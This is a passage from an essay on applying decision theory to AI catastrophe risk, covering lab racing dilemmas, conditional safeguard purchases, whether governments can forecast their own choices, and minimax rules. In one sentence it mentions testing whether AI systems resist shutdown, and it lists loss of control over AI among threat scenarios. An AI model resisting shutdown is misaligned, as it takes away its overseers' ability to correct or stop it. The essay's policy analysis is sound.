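### Who is deciding?

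As with the climate scenarios, which conditions to fix depends on who is deciding. In the table, a lever is something the decision-maker can choose, a state is something she can't influence, and a response is something she can influence but not choose.

| | AI lab | Legislature | Insurer | Private citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute growth | Lever for its own purchases; mostly a state elsewhere | Partly a lever, through export controls and permits for data centres | State | State |
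| Regulation | Mostly a state, though lobbying can influence it | Lever at home; a state or a response abroad | State | State |
| The lab's own conduct | Lever | Response to the law | Response to the policy's terms if it insures the lab; otherwise a state | State |
| Rivals' conduct | Response if they react to the lab; otherwise a state | Response at home; a state or a response abroad | State | State |

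For a citizen deciding how much to save for retirement, or an insurer pricing an ordinary life policy, all four conditions are states, so the marginal estimate is the right one. But an insurer selling liability cover to an AI lab has to estimate how the lab will behave once it has the cover, because the lab may take more risks if somebody else pays for the damage.

A lab shouldn't average over its own conduct when it is choosing that conduct. The relevant state of its rivals is how they would react to its choice. The developer in the earlier example was averaging over two such states when it saw an even chance that both rivals would slow down if it did.

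The rule gives an uncomfortable answer when rivals think alike but can't affect each other. Suppose two labs decide simultaneously and without any contact whether to slow down, and each is 90% sure that the other will make the same choice. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both race, 7% if only one slows down and 2% if both do. For each lab, slowing down is as bad as a six-percentage-point increase in that risk.

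If a lab treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, slowing down gives a total of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 7 + 6, or 8.5 points. Racing gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7, or 9.7, so slowing down looks better. But whatever the other lab does, slowing down removes at most five points of risk and adds a six-point penalty, so a lab following causal decision theory would race. If both labs race, each has a total of 10 points, compared with eight if both slow down.

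The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the general case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between "psychological twins". Critics of causal decision theory say its followers do worse in cases like this, and its defenders reply that such cases reward irrational choices. Labs can often avoid the problem, without settling the dispute, by making commitments that a rival can see and check, so that the rival is responding to what the lab does.

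### A safeguard worth buying only if growth is fast

When someone has to choose an act before learning the state, averaging over the possible states is the right way to judge that act. If they will learn the state in time to respond to it, the options should include plans that depend on it.

Suppose again that compute growth has a 60% chance of being fast. A government can buy a safeguard that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 4% if growth is fast, but only from 2% to 1.8% if it is slow. The safeguard doesn't affect growth, and its cost is equivalent to 4.5 percentage points of risk. The table adds this cost to the remaining risk.

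| Plan | Total if growth is fast | Total if growth is slow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Buy now | 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 | 1.8 + 4.5 = 6.3 | 7.6 |
| Buy only if growth proves fast | 8.5 | 2 | 5.9 |

The safeguard's average benefit is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 3.7 points, so buying it now at a cost of 4.5 points loses 0.8 points. Buying it only if growth proves fast gains 0.6 × (6 − 4.5), or 0.9 points. To find the best plan, a government needs separate figures for fast and slow growth. It would reject the safeguard if it saw only the average benefit and the cost, and would buy it at once if it saw only the figures for fast growth.

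Waiting is worthwhile only if the safeguard still works when it arrives. If the delay reduced its benefit under fast growth by more than 1.5 points, a quarter of the total, the government would do better never to buy it. Waiting also requires the government to recognise fast growth. If its measurements were right 80% of the time, whether growth was fast or slow, the plan would still gain about 0.4 points. If they were right less than about two-thirds of the time, the plan would do worse than never buying, because the government would too often buy the safeguard when growth was slow.

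Sarma and colleagues recommend plans of this kind, with observable triggers for reassessment. Two of their examples are AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks and AI that automates more than half of AI research. They also warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

The plan also depends on a decision the government hasn't made yet. If there is only an even chance that it will pay for the safeguard once growth turns out to be fast, the plan gains 0.45 points instead of 0.9. To account for this chance, the government has to predict its own decision, and some philosophers think a decision-maker can't sensibly do that.

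### Can a government forecast its own choice?

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a model of a decision must not include probabilities for the acts under consideration. These probabilities don't affect the decision-maker's choice, because she chooses the act she likes best, however likely she was to choose it. Bets don't reveal them either, because someone offered a bet on her own act only has to ask whether the winnings would make that act her favourite.

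This has a consequence for marginal estimates. If an act affects the probability of a catastrophe, anyone who knows the marginal probability and the two conditional ones can work out the probability of the act:

P(a) = [P(C) − P(C | not a)] / [P(C | a) − P(C | not a)].

The forecaster who spoke to the journalist, the civil servant and the insurer put the risk at 30% without new regulation, 5% with strict licensing and 15% overall. Her figures imply a 40% chance of no new regulation, by the formula (15 − 5) / (30 − 5). She doesn't make the law, so she can reasonably assign a probability to what it will be. But a legislature that published the same figures just before its vote would be giving itself a 60% chance of choosing licensing. On Spohn's principle, a legislature that is still deciding has no probability for its own choice, so it has no marginal estimate of the catastrophe either.

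Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, takes a slightly milder view, that such probabilities may be coherent but are useless to someone who is deliberating. Levi treats a probability as the price at which someone would accept a bet. A minister who prefers licensing and can impose it should be willing to pay up to $1 for a bet that pays $1 if she imposes it, so her probability of imposing it would be 1. If she is certain that she will impose licensing, the alternative isn't a real option for her, and she has nothing left to decide. Levi accepts that she can assign probabilities to her acts when she isn't deliberating about them.

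Hájek argues the opposite in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He rejects the link between probabilities and bets because a bet can change the thing it is about. Someone who is sure of falling asleep tonight would be much less sure with a million dollars depending on it. He also argues that rational people can doubt whether they will choose rationally, so they needn't be certain of choosing the option they prefer. And people often have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be strange if only onlookers could assign probabilities to those choices.

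Hájek adds that the ban would extend to other subjects. If he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, then while he is choosing where to go, he can't give a probability to her worrying either. For a legislature, the ban would cover share prices, investment in data centres and anything else that depends on its vote. Hájek finds the ban especially implausible for groups, which would include a legislature.

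Hájek also raises a problem for the decision rule. In the pause example, danger signs have a 30% probability overall, 72% given a pause and 16% given no pause. The formula above gives the government's probability of pausing as (30 − 16) / (72 − 16), or 25%. If the government can't have a probability for its own pause, it apparently can't have the overall probability for danger signs that the rule requires.

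Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, suggests an answer by distinguishing someone asking "What shall I do?" from an observer asking "What will happen?". The observer sees the causes of an act, but the person deciding treats her act as uncaused, so in her reasoning it isn't a sign of anything. For a government deciding whether to pause, danger signs are then 30% likely whichever option it is considering, and nobody can infer from this how likely a pause is. The interventional estimate treats a pause the same way.

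The disagreement may be partly about words. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018) argues that whether people can have probabilities for their own acts often depends on what terms such as "prediction" and "belief" mean. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, takes the thesis to be about what people should consider while deliberating, rather than which probabilities they can have. This version is more useful to a government. U(a) does not contain P(a), so a legislature can compare licensing with no licensing without estimating how likely it is to choose either.

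A government can divide the work. The ministry drafting a licensing law should compare the risk if the law passes with the risk if it doesn't. A separate forecasting office can estimate how likely the law is to pass and publish a marginal estimate for hospitals, insurers and foreign governments. Ministers shouldn't use that estimate to decide on the law, because it already depends on the office's prediction of what they will decide.

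The objection to predicting one's own choices also applies only when the choice is at hand. Spohn accepts that someone can say in summer that she is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He reads this as a forecast that she is unlikely to have a good reason to, and considers it out of place only once she has to decide. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, likewise argues that the principle covers only acts someone can perform now. The government planning to buy a safeguard if growth proves fast can therefore estimate whether its successors will pay for it. If it can bind them, for example by putting the money in a fund reserved for the safeguard, their decision becomes partly a lever.

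### When people dispute the weights

The rule requires P(K), which experts may disagree about. Often they don't have to settle the exact figure. If p is the probability of fast growth, buying the safeguard now is better than never buying it when

6p + 0.2(1 − p) > 4.5,

which means when p is above 74%. Two advisers who put fast growth at 30% and 60% can still agree that the government shouldn't buy now.

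Other methods don't use probabilities, but two of them lead to opposite choices here. The minimax rule is to choose the option with the least bad worst case. Never buying the safeguard can lead to a total of 10 points and buying now to at most 8.5, so the minimax choice is to buy now. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have. Never buying is 1.5 points worse than buying if growth is fast, and buying is 4.3 points worse than never buying if growth is slow, so the minimax regret choice is never to buy.

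Buying only if growth proves fast does as well as the better of the other two plans in both cases, so it is best or tied for best under both rules and for any value of p. A government with such a plan doesn't need to agree on weights. But if waiting reduced the safeguard's benefit by one point, the total under fast growth would be 9.5. Buying immediately would then be best under the minimax rule, while waiting would still be best under minimax regret.

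Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, looks for plans that work acceptably in many possible futures. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply its principles to governments' preparations for AI. They think it is risky to prepare mainly for the most likely danger. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners didn't anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread.

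Their scenarios cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each threat, they chose scenarios that differed as much as possible on three dimensions, including whether the harm was intended. They then rated the capabilities a government would need in each scenario and ranked them under several decision rules, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

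Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that holds up, governments could start building those capabilities before agreeing on how likely each danger is or how cautious to be. But under one rule, which counted only measures that could stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%, the most of any capability. These are pilot results. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on its list, each at most twice, and says the specific ranking is tentative.

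The ranking also contains implicit weights. It is based on the share of scenarios in which a capability passes a test, so each scenario counts equally, as in Wigley and Raper's estimate of warming. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one, and they acknowledge that their collection fits a future of very fast AI progress better than one of slow progress. They describe a similar problem in American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

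A stress test can expose a plan's weakness without an estimate of how likely the bad case is, but a government needs some idea of that probability before paying for a remedy. Suppose an extreme scenario carries a 50% risk of catastrophe, and a safeguard that helps only in that scenario would cut the risk to 20%. If the government considers the safeguard's price as bad as a 4.5-percentage-point increase in the overall risk of catastrophe, the safeguard is worth buying only if the scenario is more than 15% likely.

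Some critics object that an unprecedented catastrophe has no settled probability. For an asteroid on its way to Earth, astronomers agree about the physics, and each new observation brings their estimates closer together. For AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Suppose that under one theory advanced AI will be disastrous, that under another institutions will keep it safe, and that both predict exactly what has happened so far. In Bayes's theorem, the prior odds between the theories are multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the evidence. Here that ratio is 1, so people who started at 20% and 80% for the disastrous theory still disagree by just as much.

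This explains well why experts can look at the same evidence for years and still disagree, but only while the theories predict the same things. The theories may differ about whether AI systems will resist shutdown in tests, or whether governments will act after an accident, and people can observe both before any catastrophe. Even if the evidence never settled the matter, governments would still have to choose between acting and doing nothing.

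The usual reply is that anyone who chooses without assigning weights still applies them implicitly. Schneider gave a similar warning in 2001, that users of climate scenarios would make up their own probabilities. A government that buys the safeguard now acts as if fast growth were more than 74% likely. One purchase shows only which side of that threshold the government is acting on, not a precise probability. But its implicit weights can differ from one decision to the next, which can be expensive.

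Suppose the government also worries about slow growth, which would cause a financial crash as bad as five points of risk. It can buy full protection from the crash for the equivalent of three points. Considering this purchase alone, a government following the minimax rule would make it, because a certain loss of three points is better than a possible loss of five. Someone using probabilities would buy only if slow growth were more than 60% likely, meaning fast growth was less than 40% likely. The minimax rule therefore leads to one purchase that makes sense only if the probability of fast growth is above 74% and another that makes sense only if it is below 40%.

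| | Total if growth is fast | Total if growth is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Buy neither | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
| Buy both | 8.5 + 3 = 11.5 | 6.3 + 3 = 9.3 |

The government ends up worse off than if it had bought nothing, whether growth is fast or slow. Applying the minimax rule to both purchases together would avoid this, but governments usually make such decisions in different departments and years. Using the same weights for every decision would also avoid it, even if the weights were rough guesses.

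### A form for stating an estimate

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim for explicit claims in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. An example would be that if a model scores above a given level on a benchmark, they can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. This claim states the condition, the size of the harm, the period and the degree of confidence.

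It would also help to say whether people learn that the condition holds or make it hold. A high score on a cybersecurity benchmark may be good evidence that a model could help attackers. But if a developer raised the score by training the model on the benchmark's own questions, the danger might hardly change.

A six-entry form gives readers the information they need about an estimate. The table shows the completed form for the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate of a 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid AI progress.

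| Entry | The expert panel's 10% |
|---|---|
| Event | AI-related deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years |
| Horizon | By 2100 |
| Conditions fixed | Rapid progress: AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks |
| Learned or brought about | Not stated; most naturally "learned" |
| Weights | Each expert's own, unpublished, for regulation, safety work and AI progress after 2030 |
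| Date | 19 May to 10 June 2026 |

An insurer can't choose how fast AI progresses, so it should use the panel's 5% estimate, which doesn't assume a particular scenario. A legislature deciding whether to slow AI down needs estimates of the risk if it does and if it doesn't, but the panel wasn't asked for those.
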